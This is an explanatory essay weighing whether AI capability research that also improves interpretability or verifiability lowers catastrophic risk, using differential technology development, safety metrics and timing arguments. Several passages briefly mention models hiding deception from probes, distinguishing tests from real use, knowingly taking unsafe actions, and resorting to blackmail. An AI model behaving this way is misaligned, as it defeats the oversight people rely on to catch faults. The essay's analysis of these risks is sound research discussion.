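# Is AI capability research safer when it also improves interpretability and verifiability?

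## The claim, and what interpretability and verifiability mean

Capability research is work that makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same at lower cost. Some of it also makes the resulting system easier for people to understand or check. Researchers disagree about how such work affects catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of mass death or of a permanent loss of human control, through misuse or through AI systems acting on their own. Some think it is the best kind of AI progress available, because people become better able to understand or check the system as it gains new abilities. Others think it is still capability research, and that the gain in understanding may be too small to make up for the faster progress.

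A small example shows the attraction. Suppose someone asks a language model how many eggs are left when 17 trays of 24 eggs arrive and 9 eggs break. A small model that has to give the number at once will often get it wrong. If it first writes that 17 × 24 is 408, and then that 408 − 9 is 399, it gets such questions right more often, and anyone who reads the two lines can see where it slipped, if it did. The text that a model writes while working towards an answer is its chain of thought. One change in how the model works has improved its arithmetic and given a reader something to check. (Whether the written steps are the ones that in fact produced the answer is a further matter, and not a small one.)

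Understanding these systems takes research because of how engineers make them. A neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI, is a very large formula built from layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and passes the result on. In training, a computer sets those weights by running the network on many examples, measuring the error in each output, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce it. In reinforcement learning, the network tries something without a worked example to copy and receives a score, called the reward, for the outcome. Training then makes whatever scored well more likely.

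No engineer writes the rules that the network ends up following. The system is therefore usually opaque, meaning that people can observe its behaviour but cannot read or check the reasons for it. Reinforcement learning adds another worry because it strengthens any behaviour that earns reward, including tricks the designers never thought of.

### Differential technological development

The case for favouring research that improves both capability and understanding comes from an idea that predates language models. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) called it differential technological development and defined it as trying to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, above all any that make other technologies less hazardous. Most of his examples were protective. He wanted vaccines, sensors and protective gear to be developed before biological weapons,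 and defences against self-replicating machines to be developed before many independent powers had the machines, because it is extremely hard to stop a technology from spreading further once many parties share it.

Bostrom's original definition covered hazards of any size, but by 2019 his wording emphasized existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its whole long-term future. Nielsen (2024) records in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that the technologies to slow down were "especially ones that raise the level of existential risk", and the ones to speed up were especially those that reduce existential risks, whether from nature or from other technologies.

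Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a proposal for research funders and regulators, as one approach among others to governing innovation. They sort risk-reducing technologies into three types, which Sandberg, one of the co-authors, defines with examples in a book chapter of almost the same title, *Differential Technology Development*. A safety technology modifies the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does to a fossil-fuel power plant. A defensive technology reduces the harm but leaves the risky technology basically as it is, and Sandberg's examples are seat belts and crumple zones. A substitute technology serves the same ends with less risk, as clean energy does in place of fossil fuels. The first version of the paper, from October 2022, called this third type "low-risk substitutes". The journal version, *Risk-sensitive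 innovation* (2024), renamed the principle and kept the three types.

The addition of substitutes matters a good deal here because an AI model that is both more capable and easier to understand could replace an opaque one, much as a solar panel can replace a coal plant, whereas a vaccine does not compete with a biological weapon. But a substitute lowers risk only to the extent that it displaces the riskier technology. Solar panels that only add to the electricity supply do not reduce the amount of coal burned, and a more understandable model likewise does not reduce risk if the opaque models stay in use. Sandberg also notes that the safer technology may itself face appealing substitutes that do nothing about the risk. For example, developers may choose an equally capable but opaque design if it is a little cheaper.

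### The argument, step by step

Applied to AI, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. AI will go on becoming more capable for some time, whatever any one researcher or funder decides.
2. Researchers and funders can influence which kinds of progress come first.
3. Of two systems with equal ability, the one that people can understand or check is safer.
4. So researchers and funders should favour capability work that also makes systems easier to understand or check.

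The classic argument that progress will come anyway is Bostrom's. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance can hardly enforce a ban completely, and with some technologies a single breach could be fatal. Sandberg reviews a long record of attempted bans, from margarine to blinding laser weapons, and finds that none was completely effective. Bans can work where a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, where few people want it, or where one authority decides. They tend to fail where people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, where the incentives are strong and where many parties are involved. AI has some features of both groups. Training the largest models takes data centres that are hard to hide, which makes control easier,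 but demand is immense and there are many developers. Nielsen adds that a few years after a frontier system appears, tiny teams with limited resources can often outperform it.

He also thinks that Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. A lock on a front door is worth having even though it will not stop a determined burglar, and opposition to nuclear power seems to have stopped or long delayed certain nuclear technologies by making them expensive to develop. The argument for favouring legible AI still holds, because it depends only on the weak claim that some progress is coming, not on the claim that every particular advance is coming soon. This difference matters below, because if nobody else was about to make an advance, its discoverer could have left it alone.

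In a passage from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reproduced in the essay *Differential technological development*, Bostrom argues that a technology's effect depends on when it arrives, who develops it and in what context. He says funders can change all of this by "turning funding spigots on or off". According to Sandbrink and colleagues, steering technological development requires the ability to anticipate what a technology will do and the ability to shift its timing relative to others. They find that both are only "sometimes viable".

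Solar power is probably the best precedent. Sandberg describes how persistent support sustained it through years when it could not compete on cost, while the price of a module fell by 20% with each doubling of the cumulative volume shipped. He also notes that stopping a dangerous technology requires every capable actor to abstain, and with enough actors somebody will misjudge and go ahead. But a protective technology needs only one willing funder to get started, even if all the others wrongly turn it down. He expects the approach to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are unpredictable and mixed, and language models are among the most general-purpose technologies.

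The claim that legible systems are safer at equal ability is probably mostly true. People who can find out why a system acts as it does have a better chance of catching a fault before millions of users depend on it, and of telling a repaired fault from a hidden one. But this helps only if somebody looks and has the power to act on what they find. A legible model that its developer releases without examining it is no safer than an opaque one, and could be less safe if its reputation makes users careless. Comparing systems at equal ability also leaves out any danger from the extra ability that capability research, by definition, produces.

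### Safer than what?

Saying that this kind of research is good for safety can mean that it is safer than ordinary capability research, or that doing it lowers risk compared with not doing it. As they stand, the four steps above support only the first claim.

The same difference arises in energy policy. A gas-fired power station emits less carbon dioxide per unit of electricity than a coal-fired one, so gas is better for the climate if a utility is going to build one or the other. But compared with building nothing, a gas station adds emissions unless it allows an old coal station to close.

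Similarly, suppose a laboratory finds a training method that makes models much more capable and somewhat easier to interpret. This is better than a method that makes them equally capable but no easier to interpret. Compared with finding no method at all, it gives the world more powerful models sooner, less time to prepare for them, and a partial view of what goes on inside them. It may still lower overall risk if it replaces opaque methods across the industry. Otherwise, the same work can be safer than ordinary research but riskier than doing no such research. The result depends on five questions that the comparison alone does not answer.

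The right comparison also depends on who is asking. A researcher who will work on capabilities in any case only needs to compare a project with other capability research. A funder who could decline to fund the project needs to know whether the world is better off with it than without it. Someone who could instead work on safety methods that don't improve capabilities should require even more of a project, since it might reduce risk a little when their other work could reduce it a lot.

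Even work that aims purely at safety does not automatically pass the harder test. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* argues that studying models' inner workings can introduce risks that people neglect, and it names Nate Soares and Marius Hobbhahn among the researchers who have questioned whether the field is harmless. Nielsen counts himself among many who have argued that certain alignment and safety work has plausibly sped up the arrival of superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, and may have done net harm. This side effect is called a capability externality, a gain in general AI ability that arises from work meant to improve safety. These arguments concern plausible effects and include no measurements. Still, if a side effect on capability can outweigh the benefits of safety research, then research that intends to improve capability needs larger safety benefits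 to compensate.

Another reason for Nielsen's doubt is what he calls the stability problem. Making one system respect human values, or making it legible, does nothing about the systems that rival developers build. AI companies often say that they must build better systems to learn how to align them. Nielsen agrees that this is true of the narrow problem of aligning a given system, but he expects building better systems to be strongly destabilising, because it will also lead to much more capable systems that nobody has aligned.

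### Two ways to an interpretable model

Interpretability is the extent to which people can understand what a model computes, and why, from its internals or its design. It matters a lot whether they try to interpret the model after training or design it to be interpretable beforehand.

In interpretability after training, researchers study a finished network much as a biologist studies an organism that nobody designed. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property, such as uncertainty, from the network's activations (the numbers its units produce as it processes an input). Researchers also switch off part of a network and observe how its output changes. They can apply such methods to whichever model is currently the strongest without reducing its ability. However, a trained network may not divide into parts a person can understand, and a neat explanation may cover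 only a fraction of what the network does. This work doesn't improve capability on its own. It becomes capability research when somebody uses the findings, as when they helped inspire the H3 and Hyena architectures, or when engineers use what they learn about a model's internals to train or repair it.

Interpretability by design means restricting a model's structure in advance so that its parts have meanings people know. A doctor's points score for heart disease is an old, simple example. It assigns points for age, blood pressure and smoking, and the sum gives the risk. The points are the whole calculation, so they fully explain the result. Studying a finished network can't guarantee an explanation that matches its computation. The restrictions may make a model less capable, and a language model built to be interpretable is a capability advance only if it still performs at least as well as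 opaque models. Labels can also mislead, because training may put other information into a component that designers reserved for one concept.

Sandberg's footnote about nuclear weapons gives some reason to prefer building interpretability and verifiability in from the start. In the 1960s the United States began to fit its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that require a code to use the weapon. The military resented them, installation lagged for years, and somebody may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. Sandberg concludes, as security engineers do, that protections added late in a project often end up ineffective. An interpretability check that a laboratory adds in the week before release could be ineffective too.

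### Three things to verify

Verifiability is the extent to which someone who does not trust an AI system can check a claim about it or its output. It differs from interpretability, and a system can have either one without the other. If a model gives 89 × 97 as the factorization of 8,633, anyone can confirm it by multiplying, even if the model's way of finding the factors is obscure. A developer may also understand its own model well but be unable to prove anything about it to outsiders who have no access.

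An answer is the easiest thing to verify, as in the example of the factors. Often a program, called a verifier, can do the checking. A typical verifier is a test suite for computer code. Developers now train models on answers that can be checked automatically, using the verifier's decision as the reward.

Checking reasoning gives more than checking its result, because a bad argument can reach a correct answer. In mathematics, a proof assistant, such as the program Lean, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. A proof checked this way is as good as the rules and the statement proved, however the system that found it works inside. With a language-model agent, which takes actions such as running programs and reasons in readable text as it goes, validity still matters, but an overseer who searches that text for signs of sabotage also needs it to reflect the process that led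 to the action. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect a model's behaviour from its chain of thought and actions. A model could write flawless logic and still have low monitorability.

Most claims that bear on catastrophic risk are about a property of the whole system, such as that it will never help anyone design a pathogen or that it will always shut down on command. Such a claim covers every input the system could meet, which is far more than anyone can test. A mathematical proof could in principle cover all of them, but it requires a precise mathematical statement of the property, and nobody has one for "does not help to design a pathogen". The proof would also hold only as far as the mathematical description of the system and its surroundings is right.

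A model that has passed a verifier on millions of problems may still behave in unknown ways wherever no verifier exists, so checkable answers alone don't show that the whole system is trustworthy. Sandberg lists some conditions, drawn from earlier work on technological fixes, under which technology tends to solve a human problem. Among them, the fix should act directly on the cause, and people should be able to judge its effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria. Automatic checking of answers meets the second condition but does badly on the first, since wrong answers to checkable problems are not the main thing that makes powerful AI dangerous. Roughly the reverse is true of studying a network's internals, which addresses opacity directly, but researchers still argue about what counts as a correct explanation.

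### When nobody is sure which way a technology cuts

All of this assumes that people can tell in advance which technologies reduce risk, and Nielsen has serious doubts that they can. "One person's offensive technology is another person's defensive technology", he writes. One of his examples is Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, which seems purely defensive. Many analysts objected that it would upset the balance in which neither superpower dared to strike first because the other could strike back. They argued that a United States with less to fear from retaliation would be more able and more likely to attack, and that the Soviet Union might do something rash in response.

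Another of his examples comes from the founding paper, *Existential Risks*, which lists superintelligence among the technologies "especially worth promoting". Bostrom reasoned that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that an early superintelligence could shorten the most vulnerable period by advising on policy and speeding up defences against nanotechnology. Nielsen replies that this is not at all obvious, since a superintelligence that helped attackers more than defenders would make matters worse. He suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as protective, and he wonders how far such judgements just follow the fears of the day, since in 2002 many people worried publicly about nanotechnology and fewer about AI. Bostrom's paper concedes, in a note on surveillance and on enhancing human intelligence, that few technologies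 are purely beneficial.

The 2002 judgement was not simply a mistake. Nielsen himself now thinks it at least plausible that using superintelligence to develop protective technologies will prove essential. Sandberg reports a current form of the argument, which holds that the world's present vulnerability is itself a continuing danger, so a cautious but speedy approach to AI is best. He describes the question as widely debated. Anyone who accepts the argument will worry much less that legible capability research speeds up AI.

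Sandberg is also somewhat more hopeful about prediction in general, though one of his own examples is a spectacular failure of foresight. In the 1960s, Soviet military censors saw no reason to block open publication of Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, and American engineers translated it and used it for the stealth bomber. Sandberg replies that foresight is unreliable but sometimes works. We can know in advance, for example, that solar power is roughly good and a new long-lived environmental toxin is roughly bad. He thinks anticipation is easier when the risk comes from a defining feature of the technology, when improvements are incremental, or when the technology spreads slowly or under control. Research that makes AI both more capable and easier to understand meets these conditions poorly. Published methods spread quickly, and a tool for reading a model's internal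 states will help an inspector look for deception, an engineer look for efficiency gains, and an attacker find which part of the network produces refusals.

Nielsen still accepts the category. Fire-retardant building materials and safer aircraft clearly belong in it. He advises using it with caution, regularly re-evaluating whether a given line of work still qualifies, and getting the evaluations from independent and diverse sources. He also wonders whether prediction markets could help. Independence matters for AI because a company that sells capability has an obvious interest in finding that its own research is protective. The verdict on a technique can also go out of date even if the technique stays the same. It may be used mostly for inspection when it is new, and mostly for building stronger models a few years later, once engineers have learnt to exploit it.

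## How to judge whether a capability advance raises or lowers catastrophic risk

Suppose a lab finds a training method that makes its models better at programming and their internal states easier to interpret. Whether this lowers catastrophic risk depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Is a system built with the advance safer than an equally able system built without it?
2. How much sooner do dangerous abilities arrive because of the advance?
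3. Does the advance replace opaque systems, or does it strengthen them too?
4. Does the safety property survive as models grow and as training pushes against it?
5. Who uses the advance, and for what, and does it make developers more careful or let them release sooner?

Legible systems are probably safer at equal ability, but the laboratory's models have also become better programmers, which can make them better at breaking into computers. The added risk depends on how soon someone else would have developed that ability. If three other laboratories were a month away from the same discovery, the laboratory's work brings the danger forward by a month at most. Near-simultaneous discoveries are common in AI. Paul Christiano, who headed the non-profit Alignment Research Center in 2023, has pointed out that chain of thought was discovered independently several times within two months of the release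 of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He thinks it spread slowly at first because few people had access to the model and the technique did not yet work very well.

If the new method works only on a readable kind of network, laboratories have to give up their opaque networks to get the programming gain. If it works on any network, they can get the gain without trying to interpret the network. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, as a safety technique that also improved performance. Bucknall and colleagues expect governments to hesitate over joint safety research because it may also give a rival stronger models. They think research on ways to verify claims about AI may suit such cooperation particularly well.

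Training may also make a model less readable. Suppose the laboratory rewards its models whenever a probe finds no trace of deception. A model can earn that reward either by not deceiving anyone or by representing deception in a way the probe misses. A developer who can read its model may find a fault and hold the model back, or may find nothing, feel reassured, and release it sooner.

### A ratio and a gap

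The answers can easily conflict, so a single number that sums them up would be convenient. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) suggests something close to one, though it is meant for safety research. The paper starts from the observation that greater intelligence can help or harm safety. A more intelligent model can more easily avoid accidents, but also do deliberate damage, and a knowledgeable and rigorous agent is not necessarily honest or kind.

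They then imagine a researcher who wants to improve on a model A. Models B and C both get better safety scores than A. B has the same general ability as A, and C has more. B is clearly an improvement, but nobody can tell whether C is without knowing what its extra ability will do. Much real research produces models like C, with gains in both safety and general ability. For example, pretraining, the long first stage of training on a large body of data, makes models more accurate and less likely to fail on unusual inputs. Truthfulness combines accuracy, honesty and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right). Since accuracy is a general ability, Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on honesty and calibration.

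They advise researchers to measure a method's effect on both a safety score and a proxy for general ability, such as image recognition accuracy, and then to show that safety has improved relative to general ability. They loosely call this improving "a safety-capabilities ratio". They add that more cautious researchers should avoid gains in general ability altogether. Their example is anomaly detection, where a model flags inputs unlike anything it saw in training. More accurate image models tend to be better at this anyway, so a method that improves detection only by improving accuracy makes the model no safer than it would have been by default. Other methods improve detection with little change in accuracy.

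This is a useful habit of mind, and it would help identify much of the capability work that is labeled as safety. But it can mislead when treated as arithmetic. Suppose we could score safety and capability on the same scale, and that the world stands at 6 for safety and 10 for capability (these numbers are invented).

| Situation | Safety | Capability | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any advance | 6 | 10 | 0.60 | 4 |
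| An advance adds 3 to safety and 4 to capability | 9 | 14 | 0.64 | 5 |
| Pure capability work adds 4 to capability | 6 | 14 | 0.43 | 8 |

The mixed advance improves the ratio but widens capability's lead over safety, so the ratio alone doesn't show that this advance is somewhat worse than no advance at all. It is still far better than pure capability work, which leaves a gap of 8.

The ratio of safety to capability rises whenever an advance adds more safety per point of capability than the existing ratio, which is 0.6 in this example. The gap shrinks only if the advance adds more safety than capability. An advance that adds 4 points of capability therefore improves the ratio if it adds more than 2.4 points of safety, but narrows the gap only if it adds more than 4. Between those two figures, the ratio improves while the gap widens. The lower the ratio is to begin with, the easier it is for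 an advance to look good by this measure.

The choice of units can also reverse the conclusion. Elsewhere in their paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika count reliability in nines, so a system that works 90% of the time has one nine and one that works 99% of the time has two. Suppose an advance raises reliability from 90% to 99% and a capability score from 50 to 60. The ratio of reliability to capability falls from 1.8 to 1.65 if reliability is measured in percentages, but rises from 0.020 to 0.033 if it is measured in nines.

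### The safety range and the capability frontier

Subtracting capability from safety makes sense only if both are measured on the same scale. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a simple model from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that provides such a scale. A developer's capability frontier is the most capable system it has developed or deployed. Its safety range is the highest level of capability it could develop or deploy safely. Both are levels of capability, so we can compare them directly, and the developer is safe as long as the range stays above the frontier.

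With a range of 6 and a frontier of 10, the developer in the example is already building systems it cannot handle, and the mixed advance widens the gap from 4 to 5. If it had started with a range of 12 and a frontier of 10, the same advance would bring them to 15 and 14, which is still safe, although the margin would halve from 2 to 1. A second advance of the same kind would bring them to 18 and 18, and a third to 21 and 22, at which point the developer could no longer handle its most capable systems. A series of advances can therefore end badly even if the first does no harm and no single project looks reckless.

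Speed matters in this model even if the safety range doesn't change. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine development running twice as fast. Each generation of models is then replaced in half the time, so safety researchers have half as long to study it or use it in their work, and they will have done less by the time each new level arrives. The paper is about racing states, which also cut corners in other ways, so its conclusions only partly apply to a single research result. The point about time does apply, in proportion to how much the result speeds up development.

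The model also includes what Carlsmith calls capability restraint, the ability to stop or steer development when a system turns out to be unsafe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a developer gains little from learning that it should stop if it cannot do so. A laboratory whose AI systems are easy to interpret may know that it has gone past its safety range and still continue because of heavy competitive pressure.

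In a reply below his essay *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith notes that developers differ in their ranges and frontiers, and that both have many dimensions. The differences between developers matter a lot for published research. Suppose the laboratory publishes its training method, and a competitor, also at 6 and 10, copies the part that improves programming but ignores the part about reading internal states. The competitor ends up at 6 and 14, the same as if it had done pure capability work.

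### Do safety scores measure safety?

Any such comparison needs a measure of safety that does not simply rise with ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) checked whether the usual safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, provide one. They scored 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, ranging from school mathematics to medical questions. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the weighted mix of the 12 test scores that varied most between models. This mix accounted for about 71% of the variation in the scores, and each model's score on it served as its capability score.

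They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the reverse order. They scored every safety benchmark so that higher means safer. For comparison, the ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low.

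| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
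| Calibration error | Matching confidence to accuracy | 20.1% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge that helps make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks largely tracked general ability. A developer could train a larger model, get a higher TruthfulQA score, and announce progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They also found that training compute correlated with TruthfulQA scores at 83.1%. So a better TruthfulQA score from a new, more legible and more capable model is very little evidence that it is safer than an opaque model of the same ability.

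The two usual measures of calibration show how easily this can happen. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's stated probabilities and what turned out to be true. It correlates with accuracy at 95.5%, while calibration error, the other measure, correlates at 20.1%. The Brier score tracks accuracy so closely because it adds a calibration term to a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. It is fine for comparing two ways of calibrating the same model, but across different models it mostly measures accuracy.

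Calibration is also a small example of a safety property that training weakens. Chat models, which are trained further to be useful in conversation, had a calibration error 11.5% higher on average than the base models they started from, though nobody intended to make them worse at judging their own confidence.

These figures support only limited conclusions. They don't directly measure interpretability, because Ren and colleagues left out transparency for lack of well-established benchmarks. We also can't infer from a correlation across 26 models how one change would affect one model. And a property can matter for safety even if it improves with ability. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable models will probably have more of such a property, but they argue that safety researchers should then work on problems that greater scale will not solve.

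The strongly negative figure for biological weapons follows almost automatically, since a model that gets better at biology also gets better at the dangerous parts of it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes the same point with GPT-5, which people may judge less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-2 could not have helped design a weapon. A comparison at equal ability therefore needs to be considered together with the question about timing.

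In later work on agents, the relationship between capability and safety is less stable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for agents, used different tests, so it is not a replication. Its first 21 models showed a correlation of −0.45 between capability and safety, meaning that more capable models tended to score as less safe. Another 19 models gave +0.07, and all 40 together gave −0.16. Among models from the same developer, the correlations varied in sign and averaged close to zero. Models with similar knowledge scores had different safety scores depending on their developer. On one test, 11 of 22 models refused every harmful request, so the test could not rank those 11. If adding models can weaken a correlation this much, the 2024 figures in the middle of the table deserve some caution too, though the very high ones are probably more reliable.

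Another review, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), covers 40 benchmarks of agents' behaviour and classes 24 of them as measuring safety only, so scores from those 24 alone can't show whether an improvement came with a change in ability. Results from several of the benchmarks show early signs that more capable models are easier for attackers to exploit or misbehave more on their own. Agents also often recognise that an action is unsafe and take it anyway. This fits the 2024 study, in which knowledge of moral norms improved with ability but avoiding flattery did not.

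### What a day is worth

Even with a perfect measure of safety, we would still need to know how much harm comes from dangerous abilities arriving sooner. In 2023, Christiano argued that bringing them forward by a day can take away less than a day of preparation, and that some advances may be worth having early even if they do nothing for safety.

He was writing about agents built from language models. If companies spend billions on larger models and only millions on turning them into agents, cheap improvements to agents go unmade and pile up like "dry tinder" until the commercial incentive grows and somebody makes them all in a rush. By then the underlying models are stronger, so the jump is more dangerous. Making some of the improvements today speeds up progress now but leaves fewer for the rush later.

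He guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day, through better agents, would slow later progress by half a day. He also guessed that a day of work when AI systems are very powerful is worth about two days of work now, and in many cases much more. By then, researchers will be able to study failures in systems close to the ones they fear, and far more of them will be working on the problem. He thinks governments respond mainly to what AI can do, so a day of policy work will also be worth more when AI is more capable.

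A short formula captures the argument. It is a reconstruction, and Christiano did not write it himself:

net value = −1 + c × w + s

The net value of an advance is −1 + c × w + s, measured in units of the value of one day now. The −1 is the day lost to acceleration, c is the time returned later as a share of that day, w is the value of a later day, and s is the safety gained at equal ability. With his guesses of 0.5 for c and 2 for w, and no safety gain, the sum is −1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0 = 0. The acceleration then does no net harm or good, so any safety gain makes the advance worthwhile.

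Christiano was sympathetic to values of c from 0 to 0.9, and the answer changes completely over that range. If w stays at 2 and s at 0, the results are as follows.

| Time returned later (c) | Net value, in days | Safety gain needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | +0.8 | none |

At the bottom of his range, the safety gain has to be worth a full day of the world's preparation for the advance to lower risk. At the top, the advance could lower risk even if it made safety slightly worse. Without a safety gain, the advance breaks even when c = 1/w, where c is the number of days regained later for each day lost now, and w is how many days now a later day is worth. Someone who thinks a later day is worth four days now therefore needs only a quarter of a day back.

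Christiano's footnote makes it harder to use his argument to excuse capability research in general. He says that c averages zero over all forms of progress, because speeding up everything by one day brings the future forward by one day. Areas with little investment tend to lie above zero, since they can easily expand later, and areas with heavy investment lie below. He thinks that software and research specific to machine learning are probably all above zero, and that more and better computing hardware is well below. A negative c means that a day gained now brings further acceleration later. If c is −0.5 and w is still 2, the net value is −2. So a researcher who claims that slower progress later will offset an advance's acceleration needs a reason to think that its field is neglected now and will not stay neglected. Agents fit that description less well now than they did in 2023, because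 they have attracted investment since.

He also considered the opposite view, that acceleration now builds momentum and leads to more acceleration later. He thought that theory and the previous ten years of AI both counted against this view, but did not claim to have settled the question. As an analogy, he imagined that humanity had trained GPT-4 in 2012, for 250 million dollars, on a larger number of worse computers. He thought the world would have been safer, because further progress would have been more expensive and easier to regulate. But he was less sure about acceleration in 2023 and thought it was harmful on balance, because society had begun to invest much more in understanding and adapting to AI.

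He leaned towards thinking better agents were good on balance, partly because he expected agents built from readable steps to be safer than larger models of equal ability. But he was hesitant about deliberately speeding up their development, and he strongly discouraged anyone from doing so as a way to improve safety, because capability researchers would make the same improvements anyway.

The value of a later day depends partly on whether safety research needs stronger models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list this need among the arguments for racing, since stronger models give researchers better systems to study and may do some of the research themselves. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* (2026) examined 477 papers and posts about AI safety published between 2019 and 2025, using a language model to score how far each one's main result depended on the most advanced models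 of its time. By these scores, 13 (2.7%) could not have reached their result without such models. For another 32.9%, stronger models helped but were not essential, and 64.4% used weaker models or none. Among the most cited quarter, the share that needed the most advanced models was 7.3%.

These figures count against the claim that safety research must work at the frontier. They count less against the claim that research time is more valuable later, because even a second-rate model in 2025 was far better than anything available in 2019. For example, the study rated a paper on AI agents that resort to blackmail as not dependent on the frontier because DeepSeek-R1 also did it, but no such model existed a few years earlier. The share of work that used weaker models or none also fell from 88.0% before 2023 to 61.3% in 2023, about when capable chat models became available. And published papers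 can't include results that require models nobody has built yet. Interpretability depended on advanced models less than most areas, with 86.5% of its 104 papers using weaker models or none, so the case for waiting until models are stronger seems weakest there.

### A survey on acceleration

Open Philanthropy (since renamed) faced this trade-off in November 2023, when it invited researchers to apply for funding to measure what language models can do in the real world. In *Two New Requests for Proposals*, Cotra (2023) presented this work as a way to build scientific understanding while experts disagreed about how capable the models would become. She also expected it to bring superhuman AI closer, since it could show companies what they might sell and help researchers improve their models. She thought the benefits outweighed this risk, but she worried about the unilateralist's curse. When any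 one of many people can act alone, the one who most overestimates the benefits is the most likely to act.

So she first wrote to 47 fairly senior people who had worked full-time on existential risk from AI for several years, as her *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* reports. She tried to include the main schools of thought and sent everyone a one-page summary of the risks and benefits. She mainly asked whether the funding would be good or bad overall, leaving aside what else the money could do.

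Thirty of the 47 people asked replied. Eleven answered "positive", 14 "lean positive", one "lean negative" and none "negative", while four had no idea. Their first instincts were more mixed: 16 liked the idea and 11 felt torn. Even if all 17 who did not reply had been opposed, a majority (25 of 47) would still have been in favour.

The survey's result depends on whom Cotra chose to ask, as she acknowledged, and the respondents were judging a plan to measure capabilities rather than increase them. One respondent, Oliver Habryka, thought that small training runs costing less than a million dollars were probably fine, but that a five-million-dollar run to train advanced models on a wide range of game environments would be bad. He was also more confident in the net benefit of Cotra's proposal than in that of general interpretability research. The survey is good evidence that a well-informed group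 did not see some acceleration as a reason to stop, but it is not proof that the group was right.

Nate Soares, who answered "no idea", raised the strongest objection to the timing argument. He agreed that some view of what models can do is probably necessary, but he saw no workable plan for what to do once people realise that dangerous abilities have arrived. He expected developers either to carry on into disaster, for example by training models against their own transparency tools, or to realise how much trouble they were in and slow down a great deal. If developers carry on regardless, an extra day near the end is worth little, which means a lower w. Christiano's middle estimate gives −0.5 with w at 1 instead of 2, and −0.75 with w at 0.5. Soares wanted people to put their effort into hard limits on capabilities straight away.

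Christiano would presumably reply that people take a danger more seriously when they can see it. That is plausible for governments and the wider research community, but less clear for a company whose competitors are a few months behind.

### More careful, or just sooner

Soares also thought there was a good chance that tests of dangerous abilities would give a false sense of security, and evidence from a model's internals could do the same. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, with a safety range of 12 and a frontier of 10, adopts a new interpretability method that raises the range to 15. The developer believes the range is now 18 and releases a system at 17. Without the method, it would have stopped at 12, so a method that did raise the safety range has also led the developer to run a system it cannot handle.

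Hendrycks and Mazeika considered this objection in 2022. They replied that many companies had no credible safety effort, but that the field should guard against false security in future. The leading developers now have safety teams and publish safety tests, so the warning has more force today than the reply. Bucknall and colleagues add a commercial concern, that developers can reuse safety advances to make a system more suitable for release. Predictable behavior makes a model easier to sell, for example to a bank or a hospital.

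The best evidence on this question would come from real release decisions, but they need careful interpretation. Suppose a developer reports that its researchers examined a new model's activations, found signs that the model could tell tests from real use, and judged the remaining risk acceptable. This would show that the tools were good enough to find something worth reporting, but not whether a worse finding would have stopped the release, whether the reassuring findings led the developer to release the model sooner, or whether the model has faults the tools can't detect.

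A delay would be more informative, particularly if the developer had written down beforehand which finding would cause one. An outsider would still want to know how long the delay lasted, whether the developer repaired the fault or only trained the model until the tool stopped detecting it, and whether a competitor released something similar in the meantime.

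## New architectures that grew out of interpretability findings: H3 and Hyena

In December 2022 and February 2023, two overlapping teams centred on Stanford University published neural-network designs called H3 and Hyena, which were intended to process long texts with less computation than the standard design. Both drew on a discovery that the AI company Anthropic had made while studying the inner workings of language models for safety reasons. The case is useful because the papers document most of the path from the finding to its use. It also set off a public argument about whether interpretability researchers should publish their findings.

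### Induction heads

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, a design built around attention. For each token, an attention head calculates how relevant every earlier token is and then mixes in information from the most relevant ones. Each layer has many such heads running in parallel.

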